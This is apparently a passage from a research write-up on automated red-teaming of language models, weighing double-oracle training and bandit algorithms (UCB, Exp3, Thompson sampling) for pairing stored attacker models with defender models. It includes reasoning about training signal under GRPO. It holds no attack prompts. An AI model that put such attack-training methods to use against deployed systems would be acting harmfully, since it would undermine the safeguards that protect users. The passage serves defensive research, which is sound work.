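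Training a language model produces a good reply to its opponents, but not necessarily the best one, so a new attacker may fail to beat the current defenders because its training run was poor. The method could then stop while serious weaknesses remain. GPT-Red's training against a suite of past models resembles the attacker's half of step 3, but the double oracle method would also compute how often to use each defender.

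### Where a bandit could fit

A bandit algorithm could choose which stored attacker to run against which stored defender, instead of testing every pair equally often. The setting suits this approach because the developer controls both sides, as in the self-play experiments where Abe and colleagues found that Thompson sampling beat UCB.

UCB for matrix games would run a newly trained attacker at once, because it gives every untried pair a large bonus, and would keep running it until the bonuses had shrunk. Exp3 would need a starting weight for the new attacker. If that weight were the average of 20 existing ones, the attacker would get about 5% of the attacks at first. UCB would therefore evaluate new attackers sooner, but Exp3 would use fewer attacks on those that turned out to be weak.

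The equilibrium is not necessarily the best guide to which pairs to run for further training. With groups of 16 attacks and a success rate of 1%, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and under GRPO such a group gives the attacker no training signal. A pair with a success rate near 50% almost always gives a useful one. A bandit that chooses training opponents might therefore do better if rewarded for learning progress rather than harm.

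None of the experiments above compares Exp3, UCB and Thompson sampling as ways to choose among stored models. Wang and colleagues came closest with their replay rule, but they used it to choose among stored prompts and goals, and compared it only with uniform sampling.
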